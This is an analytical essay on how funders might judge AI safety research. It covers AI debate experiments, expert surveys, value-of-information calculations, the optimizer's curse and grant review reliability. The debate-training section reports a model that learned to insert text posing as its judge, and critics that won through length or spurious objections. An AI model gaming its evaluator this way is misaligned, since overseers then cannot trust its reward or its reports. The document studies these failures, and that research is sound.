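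Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate on programming and logic puzzles, where the judge could see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed. They scored the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averaged the two, so that a judge could not do well by accepting everything. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critics in those two pairings were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken.

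Elasky and colleagues therefore propose checking, before anyone uses debate, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They describe this pattern as a hypothesis, and they found it in the same five pairings that it explains. For now it is an after-the-fact repair, but a good one, because it predicts which new pairings will benefit. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which is less encouraging. The theorem gets its power from long exchanges, so if a single critique provides nearly all the benefit, a sceptic can say that criticism works and the rest of debate is unnecessary.

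*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence with human judges and no hidden text. Two copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

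This is another confirmed prediction, and it answers part of the worry about hidden text. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Weaker AI judges also gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. An assessor who wants people to make the final decisions can be encouraged, but one who plans to train systems on millions of debates needs AI judges. Even human judges have a weakness that training could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

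### Training with debate

The debaters in all of these experiments had little or no training against the judge. Debate was originally proposed as a training method, so its most important prediction is about training. A model trained on a judge model's ratings tends to learn to exploit the judge's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Debate should slow this down, because the opposing debater is rewarded for pointing out the exploit.

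Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. In the ordinary set-up, the judge saw only the solution. The model soon learned to insert remarks posing as the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When debate added a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, against 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

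The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so do not know when to stop training. Two simpler remedies, showing the judge a pair of solutions and making the model number its steps, did worse than the ordinary set-up, so not just any change would have produced this result. Kenton and colleagues also correctly predicted that a further round of debate would help a judge they had deliberately weakened. This suggests that rebuttals may be useful in training, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them without training.

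But the success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues then restricted critiques to at most 150 words. They added the limit in response to this failure rather than deriving it from the theory, and it prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors. They now expect debate training to teach players to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrain them. In a similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026, accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model it started from. A sceptic could reply that word limits have only postponed the same result.

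Lechner and colleagues question whether the theory applies to training. They argue that it shows a winning strategy exists, but not that debaters who start out ignorant of the judge's standards can find it. They constructed problems that two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes, but two opposed debaters cannot learn. They also found that the judge's errors can do more damage in debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where a few wrong labels cause roughly as many extra mistakes. In some debate problems, the learner makes only d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least some fixed multiple of d × k if the judge is wrong k times. With d = 20, five wrong verdicts could lead to something like a hundred mistakes.

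These cases were specially built, and nobody knows how common they are in practice, but they challenge the hard core. Changing the number of rounds only adjusts the belt, whereas concluding that the two systems should cooperate means giving up the idea that competition brings out the truth. Irving takes the general worry seriously. He and the other founders of Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation, write that debate is useless if training cannot reach the safe outcomes that the theory describes. They treat debate as one of several bets, any of which could fail.

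### What the criteria would have told a funder

At the end of 2022, the record of AI debate was mainly a theorem about debaters that could not exist, a small experiment with images, an obstacle that nobody had overcome and two failed tests with people. By Laudan's measure, it was hardly progressing. A funder with a three-year limit would have stopped, while a follower of Lakatos would probably have called it young and waited. By December 2026, several of its new predictions have come true, in hidden-text debates, with human judges and in training. There have also been some repairs and at least one clear retreat. This record makes the programme modestly progressive by Lakatos's standard, and its rate of progress is now high, with at least ten papers in 2026.

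Research on debate progressed slowly partly because AI models were not yet good enough debaters, which a funder could have checked. In 2023, skilled people could already help a judge by debating, but GPT-4 could not. This does not prove that patience is generally rewarded. Debate is an example here because it survived, and programmes that produced nothing before their funders lost patience leave fewer papers behind.

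For the next grant, the funder could turn the open disagreements into milestones. Researchers could run Elasky and colleagues' two checks on ten new pairings, and write down which pairings they expect to benefit before anyone sees a debate. They could also test whether the training result holds on questions that have no simple answer key, such as long summaries, with experts assessing a sample afterwards. Kenton and colleagues call this the most important question still open. A third milestone could be to try to remove the word limit without the critic taking over.

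Support could then shift as Penn and Bauer suggest. If the checks fail to predict which pairings benefit, the funder might move money from AI judges to human ones, where Carro and colleagues had better results. If training with debate does no better than ordinary training when the answer key is removed, the case for debate as a training method would be much weaker, and a funder who had agreed to that test would have a good reason to stop paying for it. Some theorists would object, perhaps rightly, that the judge was too weak or the debates too short, and they could make that case to another funder.

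## Calculating what an unproven technique is worth

A funder who can afford either AI debate or the lying detector, but not both, might reasonably want a number for what each is worth. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) produced such numbers in *Expert Survey*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked experts to rate them. Debate ranked 32nd among the 76 areas that received enough ratings for a score.

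### Importance times tractability

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated research areas of their choice on importance and tractability, using a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance score by its average tractability score to get a measure they called promise, which has a maximum of 25.

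Each score is importance multiplied by tractability. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, with 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models have dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities scored 20.22, tests for deception and scheming 20.19, and monitoring of AI agents 19.70. Debate scored 14.35 (4.10 × 3.50). Theoretical work on why deep learning succeeds took the bottom places.

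Multiplying importance by tractability makes some sense, because spending $10 million on a vital problem does little good if nobody can make progress on it. But the ranking depends on very few people. Three experts rated the importance of the top area and four rated its tractability. If a fourth expert had given its importance a neutral 3, the area would have dropped to joint fourth. The three areas at the bottom had only three raters each. Small groups produce extreme averages, both high and low, even when the things they rate are much alike.

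The experts also picked their own fields. People who have spent years on a problem presumably tend to think it matters, and few people would volunteer to rate their own field and then call it intractable. That 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable is therefore a weaker signal for funders than O'Brien and colleagues took it to be. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check how much the raters favoured their own work. Another 29 areas, including all those under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, had too few ratings for a score.

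The two-year window lowers the scores of slow or expensive work. Controlling access to a model's parameters averaged 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this problem and list such areas separately, as candidates for larger and longer programmes. The score also doesn't account for harm that the research might cause. One respondent worried that research in the top-ranked area would help developers build more dangerous models as well as safer ones.

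Averages also hide disagreement. Designing AI systems so that people can prove things about them scored 13.06 for promise, the same as access control, but the twelve experts who rated it disagreed sharply about its tractability. Their ratings had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 1.7 on a five-point scale. Some evidently thought $10 million would help a great deal, and others thought it would hardly help. A funder might spend some of the money to find out who was right before committing the rest, but a product of two averages doesn't account for that option.

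### Two techniques and a pilot

Suppose a funder has $10 million. Technique A reliably yields one unit of benefit for every $1 million spent. Technique B costs $9 million and has a 10% chance of yielding 80 units; otherwise it yields nothing. A unit can be any measure of benefit that the funder is willing to apply to both techniques.

The usual way to compare a sure thing with a gamble is by expected value, the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. For B this is 0.1 × 80 = 8. Putting the spare million into A would raise the total to 9, but spending everything on A is still better. B would also do badly in the survey, because an expert who gives it a one in ten chance of working can hardly agree that the money would bring progress.

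Now suppose that $1 million buys a pilot, a small study that shows for certain whether B works. That leaves $9 million, which is just enough for B. If B works, the funder pays for it and gets 80 units. If not, the funder spends the $9 million on A and gets 9. The whole plan is worth

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 9 = 16.1.

B is no better than it was before. The plan is worth more because the funder can now choose after seeing the result.

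Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. Suppose this one gives a positive result 80% of the time when B works and 20% of the time when it doesn't (a false alarm).

- There is an 8% chance that B works and the pilot is positive. The funder buys B and gets 80 units, which adds 6.4 to the expected value.
- There is an 18% chance of a false alarm. The funder buys B and gets nothing.
- There is a 74% chance of a negative result. The funder buys A and gets 9 units, which adds 6.66.

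The total is about 13.1, still well above 10. Most positive results are false alarms, since B works in only 8 of every 26 cases that test positive. But a 31% chance of 80 units is worth about 25, compared with 9 for the alternative. Missing a B that works also loses 71 units, while a false alarm loses only 9. The pilot could therefore give false alarms in half the cases where B doesn't work, and the plan would still be worth 10.6.

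If the funder learns nothing from the pilot, B still has a 10% chance of success and an expected value of 8. The funder spends the remaining $9 million on A and ends with a value of 9, having wasted $1 million on the pilot.

### What information is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the gain from learning something before making a choice. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, from the value of sample information, which comes from a particular study of a particular size. With a free and perfect pilot, the funder could expect 17.1 units instead of 10, so perfect information is worth 7.1 units. The error-prone pilot is worth about 4.1 units before subtracting its cost. Either pilot would cost one unit.

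The guide also defines the value of learning a single input. Suppose an expert could tell the funder whether a working B would yield 75 units or 85. That information would be worth nothing for this decision, because the funder would act the same way in either case. Without a pilot, the funder would choose A, and with a perfect pilot, the funder would choose B if it worked.

Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, recommended this kind of analysis to funders of medical research. They complained that funders mostly set priorities by expert consensus, which is often opaque and vulnerable to special interests. To do the calculation, a funder must at least name the decision that a study is supposed to improve.

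Calculations like these usually assume the funder is risk neutral, caring only about the average result. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that other measures exist for people who mind risk, and those might matter here. Nine times out of ten, a funder who buys the perfect pilot ends up with 9 units instead of 10, and may have to explain this to a board that sees only the one case. The example also ignores deadlines and the possibility that other funders are sharing the work.

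Pilots do have benefits that the example leaves out. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, describes a pilot study as a way to test a larger study's methods and find problems early, which helps researchers estimate the larger study's costs and benefits. He also argues that an experiment's worth depends partly on its equipment, because a sensible laboratory buys instruments that can help answer several questions. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie are equipment of this kind, because anyone who builds a new detector can test it on them. If the pilot for B produced test models worth one unit, the funder would lose nothing even if B failed.

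### Experiments that cannot lose

Physicists sometimes justify an expensive experiment by arguing that they will learn something important whatever happens. Fischer (2024), in *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, analyses such arguments by way of an experiment's expected gain in knowledge. With two possible outcomes, O₁ and O₂, this is

Pr(O₁) × gain(O₁) + Pr(O₂) × gain(O₂).

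If both gains are large and the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, the total is large however the probability divides between them.

His main example is the search for the Higgs boson. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists disagreed about whether it would find the particle. But their theory implied that without a Higgs boson, certain collisions would have a probability greater than 1 at high enough energies, which is impossible. So either the Higgs or something else new had to appear at or below a known energy, which the collider could reach.

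People who disagree about whether a technique will work can still roughly agree on the value of testing it, if failure would teach them nearly as much as success. Suppose success would be worth 8 units of knowledge and failure 6. An optimist who gives success a 90% chance values the experiment at 7.8, and a sceptic who gives it 10% values it at 6.2. If failure taught nothing, they would value it at 7.2 and 0.8. This reasoning does not help people who disagree about how much each outcome would teach them.

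Fischer sets three conditions: researchers must be able to carry out the experiment properly with reasonable effort, the assumptions behind the argument must be plausible, and every outcome must matter. The search for supersymmetry, a theory that predicts partners for the known particles, met the last two less well. Its supporters expected the collider to find these partners because the theory would otherwise need finely balanced numbers. Physicists had hoped to either confirm or reject the theory, but when no partners appeared, they ruled out only some versions of it and revised their view of how much fine balancing to allow.

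Many safety experiments are similarly lopsided. Suppose a team spends a month trying to make a model deceive its users. If the team succeeds, it has shown that the model can be made to deceive. If it fails, the model may be honest, it may have recognised the test, or the team may have missed the right approach. To make a failure more informative, the team can ask colleagues to train a second model to deceive in a known way, then search both models without being told which is which. Missing the planted deception would reveal a weakness in the search, while finding it would make a clean result on the original model some evidence of honesty.

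The bracketed-sum test comes closer to qualifying. If the invented detector fails it, the funder can withhold the year's salaries. If the detector passes, the funder can rule out disobedience as an explanation for its score, though others remain.

Almost any applicant can say that a negative result would be interesting too. Fischer gives the example of a physics experiment that seemed to show particles travelling faster than light until the researchers found a fault in the wiring. They learned something, but not what the experiment was meant to find out. A funder can ask the applicant who would act differently after a negative result. In the example of A and B, nobody would, because a funder who learns that B doesn't work buys A, as it would have done anyway. The pilot would be much closer to no-lose if another organisation were about to spend $9 million on B and would read the result.

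Fischer doesn't think every experiment should have to qualify. Such a rule would favour fields with strong theories, because exploratory researchers cannot list the possible outcomes in advance. Much research on the internals of language models is exploratory.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Estimates contain errors, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. If three techniques are all worth zero, and the estimates of their worth are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. Whoever funds that technique will be disappointed by that amount on average. With thirty techniques, the disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

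Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They published a correction (2007) after a mistake was found in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best-looking of three options really is the best 73% of the time, and its estimate is still too high by an average of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper.

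The curse affects the estimate more than the choice. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that someone may choose correctly and still be too optimistic about the result. A commenter on his post sees this constantly in early medical research, where samples are small and the option that looks best is often the most overestimated. It happens in large trials too. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when organisations run randomised tests of changes and launch the winners, the measured effects of those winners are often too high.

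Early safety research is highly prone to disappointing follow-up results. A funder may read a hundred proposals, each backed by a small experiment, and pick the few with the most striking results. The funder should then expect some disappointment the following year, even if every applicant was honest, and that disappointment does not by itself mean the funder chose badly.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

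The remedy is to correct the estimates before comparing them, with larger corrections for noisier ones. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of a website that ranked beers by readers' scores but first gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average. A beer with three perfect scores therefore stayed close to the average, while one with hundreds could score well above it.

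The same adjustment would change the IAPS ranking. Across the 76 scored areas, importance averaged about 3.8 and tractability about 3.5. If ten average ratings are added to each area, forecasting new abilities falls from first to about sixth, with a score of 15.3. Uncovering abilities that models hide or that nobody has measured, which 16 experts rated, rises from sixth to first, with 16.5. But ten is an arbitrary number, and the ranking depends on it. With one added rating, forecasting stays first, and with two, monitoring AI agents overtakes it. GiveWell reports that the beer rankings also changed dramatically when the beer site chose a different number.

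When a funder has an estimate and some idea of its likely error, but no count of reviews, there is a more general formula. It needs a prior, which is what the funder would expect of a technique of this kind before seeing the estimate. Let the prior have mean m and standard deviation s, and let the estimate be x, with noise of standard deviation n. If both follow the bell-shaped normal curve, then

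corrected mean = (m/s² + x/n²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/n²)

corrected variance = 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/n²).

The corrected mean is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted toward whichever is more certain. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, measures how much uncertainty remains.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A mature technique is estimated at 3 with noise of 0.5, and an early one at 5 with noise of 2.

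- For the mature technique, (2 + 12) ÷ (1 + 4) = 2.8, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.45.
- For the early technique, (2 + 1.25) ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 2.6, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.89.

The early technique looked far better at first, but its expected value is now slightly lower than the mature one's. A funder who must buy one today and cares only about the average result should choose the mature one. But if a technique must be worth more than 3.5 before any company would use it, the early one is more likely to qualify. It has about a 16% chance of exceeding 3.5, compared with about 6% for the mature one, because its value is much more uncertain.

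That uncertainty also makes the early technique the better one to test. If the funder could learn its true value before choosing, the expected result would rise from 2.8 to about 3.07. Learning the mature technique's true value instead would raise the expected result only to about 2.90. So the funder could correctly judge the early technique the worse purchase and still test it first.

The formula heavily discounts extravagant claims. GiveWell assumes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of X whose noise is as large as X. The corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. GiveWell meant this partly as a reply to people who argue that any imaginable chance of preventing human extinction justifies a donation.

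But this result depends on the normal curve, which makes extreme values very rare. Toby Ord, a philosopher who commented on the post, agreed that estimates need correcting but denied that a normal prior suits such cases. His objection holds for Technique B, which has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 24. A normal curve with those figures gives about a 0.1% chance of reaching 80, but the true chance is 10%. For a technique that will either transform the field or produce nothing, it is better for the funder to write down the two outcomes and their probabilities.

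### What if the inputs are invented?

B's 10% chance is a guess, and a critic can fairly object that the funder multiplied it by another guess and reported the answer to one decimal place. GiveWell partly agrees. It holds that a rough formula can leave out so much of what a person knows that stating an intuition openly is more accurate. But it also concedes that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants, and that outsiders can check a formula more easily.

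Fischer doubts that anyone can calculate an experiment's expected gain precisely, but thinks the formula still supports comparisons. Changing the inputs shows how far those comparisons hold. The table gives the value of each plan for three guesses about the chance that B works, assuming the funder makes the best choice given each pilot's result.

| Plan | 3% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
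| Spend everything on A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Buy B, spend the spare million on A | 3.4 | 9 | 41 |
| Perfect pilot, then choose | 11.1 | 16.1 | 44.5 |
| Pilot with 80% detection and 20% false alarms | 9 | 13.1 | 40 |
| Pilot that tells nothing | 9 | 9 | 40 |

Without a pilot, the choice between A and B flips when the chance passes about 11%, and no one can tell 10% from 12% for a technique that barely exists. The case for a perfect pilot depends much less on the exact estimate, since it beats both alternatives for any chance between about 1.4% and 89%. The error-prone pilot is the best plan between about 5% and 29%, so two advisers who put the chance at 6% and 25% could agree to pay for it. Outside that range, its result is worth less than the million it costs, and below about 3% or above about 34%, no result could change what the funder should do.

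Other inputs matter as much. If a working B would yield 40 units instead of 80, the error-prone pilot would no longer be worth buying, though the perfect one would. The price of the pilot matters even more. At $1.5 million, it would leave too little money to buy B, so even a perfect pilot would be useless unless someone else could make up the difference. A funder can check this with a phone call, unlike the 10%.

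After the correction for noise, which technique ranks higher depends on what we assume about the true values of comparable techniques. The early technique comes out ahead of the mature one if those values have a standard deviation above about 1.3 instead of 1, or an average above about 2.3 instead of 2. In both cases the correction still lowers the early estimate of 5 a long way, so the advice not to take it literally still applies.

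Better inputs are possible where a field agrees on what to measure. Fischer describes a comparison of 25 proposed particle colliders that scored their technical risks and estimated their costs with a 30-parameter model. This was possible because physicists accept a collider's energy and collision rate as stand-ins for what they hope to learn. Safety researchers have no such agreed measure, and it is unclear how good their experts' probability estimates are. The choice of prior is also open to dispute. GiveWell asks whether a charity that treats children for worms should be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. Someone funding a lie detector faces the same choice between comparing it with other probes, with other safety techniques or with new ideas in machine learning, and each comparison may give a different estimate.

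## How well experts predict which research will succeed

The 10% chance of success that made Technique B worth a pilot was a guess. A funder who wants a better estimate will probably ask experts. Most of the evidence on how well experts estimate such probabilities comes from machine learning and medicine, where successes are easier to count than in AI safety.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

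A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to the projects that succeed than to those that fail. A forecaster can do either without the other. For example, a reviewer who knows that four projects in ten succeed and gives every project 40% is well calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between projects.

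The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the average, over all projects, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a perfect score is zero. If a reviewer gives each of ten projects an 80% chance of success and four succeed, each success contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure 0.8² = 0.64, so her score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.40. If she had said 40% for each project, she would have scored 0.24. The table compares these with other forecasts for the same ten projects.

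| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for every project | 0.40 |
| 50% for every project | 0.25 |
| 40% for every project | 0.24 |
| 60% for five projects, of which three succeed, and 20% for the rest, of which one succeeds | 0.20 |
| 95% for the four that succeed and 85% for the six that fail | 0.43 |

The reviewer in the last row ranked every success above every failure, but she has the worst score because her probabilities are far too high. A funder with money for four projects should follow her ranking. A funder who needs a probability for a calculation like the one for Technique B should not use hers, at least until a record of her past forecasts shows how far to lower them. Such a record helps less with a reviewer who is poor at telling successes from failures, because adjusting the forecasts can't add knowledge the reviewer lacks.

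### Picking the better of two AI ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to read descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as getting a language model to ignore its safeguards, and predict which would do better. Wen and colleagues took the methods and their results from conference papers, and paired only methods that appeared in the same paper. The winner was the one that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests.

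The researchers all worked on language processing. Five of them judged the pairs on each of five topics, including alignment, and about two thirds had published on the topic they judged. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. Counting only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but that is probably too high because Wen and colleagues picked those researchers by their results on the same 45 pairs.

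The test had only 45 pairs, so a panel that was right 60% of the time in general would still do this badly nearly one time in ten. The researchers sided with the majority on their topic 75.1% of the time, whereas five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time. The experts therefore seem to have shared some views about what makes a good idea, but those views did not help them here.

One of these views may be that mathematically complex ideas are better. Wen and colleagues tested their own AI system and the experts on pairs chosen so that the more complex idea was the worse one. The complexity often misled the experts but not the system. This shows that the experts favoured complex ideas, but not that doing so is wrong on average, because the test included only cases where it fails.

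The AI system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Wen and colleagues trained further on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a tool that searches earlier papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. At least one idea in every pair came from after the model's original training data ended, so it could not simply recall the result. Without the extra training, it did little better than guessing. It beat the experts by seven pairs, which would be weak evidence on its own. The 77% is more convincing, and it means a written description can contain clues about which idea will win.

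Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their benchmark scores. They trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both when it was listed first and when it was listed second, so random guessing would score 25%. The small model scored 77.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which had no special training for the task, scored 61.1%.

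On newer problems outside language processing, such as predicting the properties of molecules, the same small model scored only 45.7%, and the best of its variants 49.1%. The subjects were unfamiliar, and the results were recent, so they were less likely to be in the model's original training data. Some of the 77.1% may therefore have come from memorization. Mule and colleagues did not test human experts, so their results don't show whether people would have handled the change better.

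*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models predict how much a proposed change would improve a system. It compared their predictions with the results of 2,653 real experiments in nine settings, from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. In five of the settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 when it had only a description of the setting and the proposed change, and 0.77 when it could also read the records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

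Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model had to select three experiments out of 16, it lost an average of 58% less gain from missing the best one if it had records from the same setting. In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models and found that access to records mattered more than the choice of model. The worst model with records scored 0.64, while the best without them scored 0.62. A senior researcher's apparent good judgement may similarly be, in part, a memory of many experiments, including unpublished failures. A funder could help its reviewers by asking every team it supports to file all its results.

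Past results can also mislead. Wang and colleagues used a simple statistical method that predicts from the most similar earlier experiments. In one case, it predicted that a new version of an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, would improve results because similar changes had mostly helped in other settings. The change made results worse because this setting already used an optimiser of that kind. Claude, without any records, predicted the loss almost exactly. A reviewer can make the same mistake as the statistical method by assuming that a technique will work because similar ones did.

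### What grant reviewers' scores predict

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), three reviewers read each grant application closely. A panel then discusses and scores roughly the better half. The NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better, and mostly funds applications in that order. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better percentiles tended to produce more publications and citations. Among applicants with similar records, a percentile ten points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations.

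Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better because the NIH seldom funds applications with much worse percentiles. Within this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better percentile than one picked from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

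These findings are compatible, because a pattern can hold across 130,000 grants and still be little help in choosing between two good ones. There is another reason the second analysis found so little.

### Why funded projects hide what reviewers can do

Both analyses cover only projects that won funding. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, show why this matters using a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed for selecting trainee pilots. When people entered training regardless of their scores, the correlation between score and completing the course was 0.64. When only the top-scoring 13% entered, it fell to 0.18, and the share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) fell from about 41% to about 3%. The test was as good as before, but the people it would have predicted to fail had been excluded. A grant panel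 could likewise be good at rejecting hopeless projects and show almost no skill at ranking the ones it accepts.

The low-scoring projects that get funded are also unusual. Lindner and Nakamura looked at 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17%. About 15% of the awards went to applications that others had outscored. Officials saw some merit in these applications and often negotiated changes to the weaker parts before funding them. Such projects may do better than their scores suggest, which would make the reviewers seem worse at predicting success than they are. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH centre that runs most of these reviews, so they had an interest in defending them, but this doesn't undermine their statistical point. They say that a fair test would have to fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, and that nobody has done one.

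There is some direct evidence that reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of this contrast comes from the scale, because the fundable scores covered a narrow band and a small difference in score could push a strong application out of it.

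Fang and colleagues agree that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones. But they argue that an agency which can fund only the top 10 or 20% has to choose among sound applications, and that reviewers' scores help little with that choice. This seems right, and it applies to a safety funder with three good proposals for every grant. Such a funder should expect to turn down many projects as good as the ones it accepts.

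### How many reviewers it takes

If two reviewers' scores are unrelated, the reviewers cannot both be measuring the same quality. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, all of which had won funding, and found no agreement about which were better. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that including only funded applications can easily reduce an estimate of agreement to zero. Using the full range of applications at two American organisations, they found agreement above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

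In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications. Half were early versions that the NIH had turned down, which gave a wider range than Pier and colleagues used. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from the applications rather than from the choice of reviewers or chance. Reliability was 0.2 with three reviewers, and reaching 0.5, which they considered a reasonable minimum, would take 12. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count, and less about the project's significance.

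Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found a reliability of between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average. If r is the reliability of one review and n the number of independent reviews, then

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If a single review has a reliability of 0.23, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.47. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviews, depending on the funder.

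Reviewers' stable personal habits accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few harsh reviewers would do little to reduce it. Specialists disagreed with one another about 15% more than members of general panels did. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and suggest that specialists may notice more problems on which informed people can reasonably differ.

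The formula also gives the number of average ratings to add to each area in the IAPS ranking, a choice that seemed arbitrary. That number is (1 − r) ÷ r, which gives the observed average a weight equal to its reliability. The Norwegian figures imply adding about two to five ratings, and the NIH figures imply adding 12. Either would move the forecasting of new abilities out of first place. Experts may rate research areas more or less reliably than reviewers rate grants, but this could be measured from the survey's own ratings.

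Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but it may not make them more accurate. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.08 to 0.67. Agreement between different panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, or effectively none. Members of each panel had persuaded one another, but different panels reached different conclusions. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of reviewers agreeing independently.

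### Base rates from medicine

When reviewers can barely tell the good proposals apart, a funder has to rely on the base rate of success. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and others (2003) followed up 101 findings that leading journals had published between 1979 and 1983, and whose authors clearly stated that the work promised a new treatment or means of prevention. About twenty years later, 27 had led to a published randomised trial, and 19 of those to at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to licensed treatments, only one of which was in wide use.

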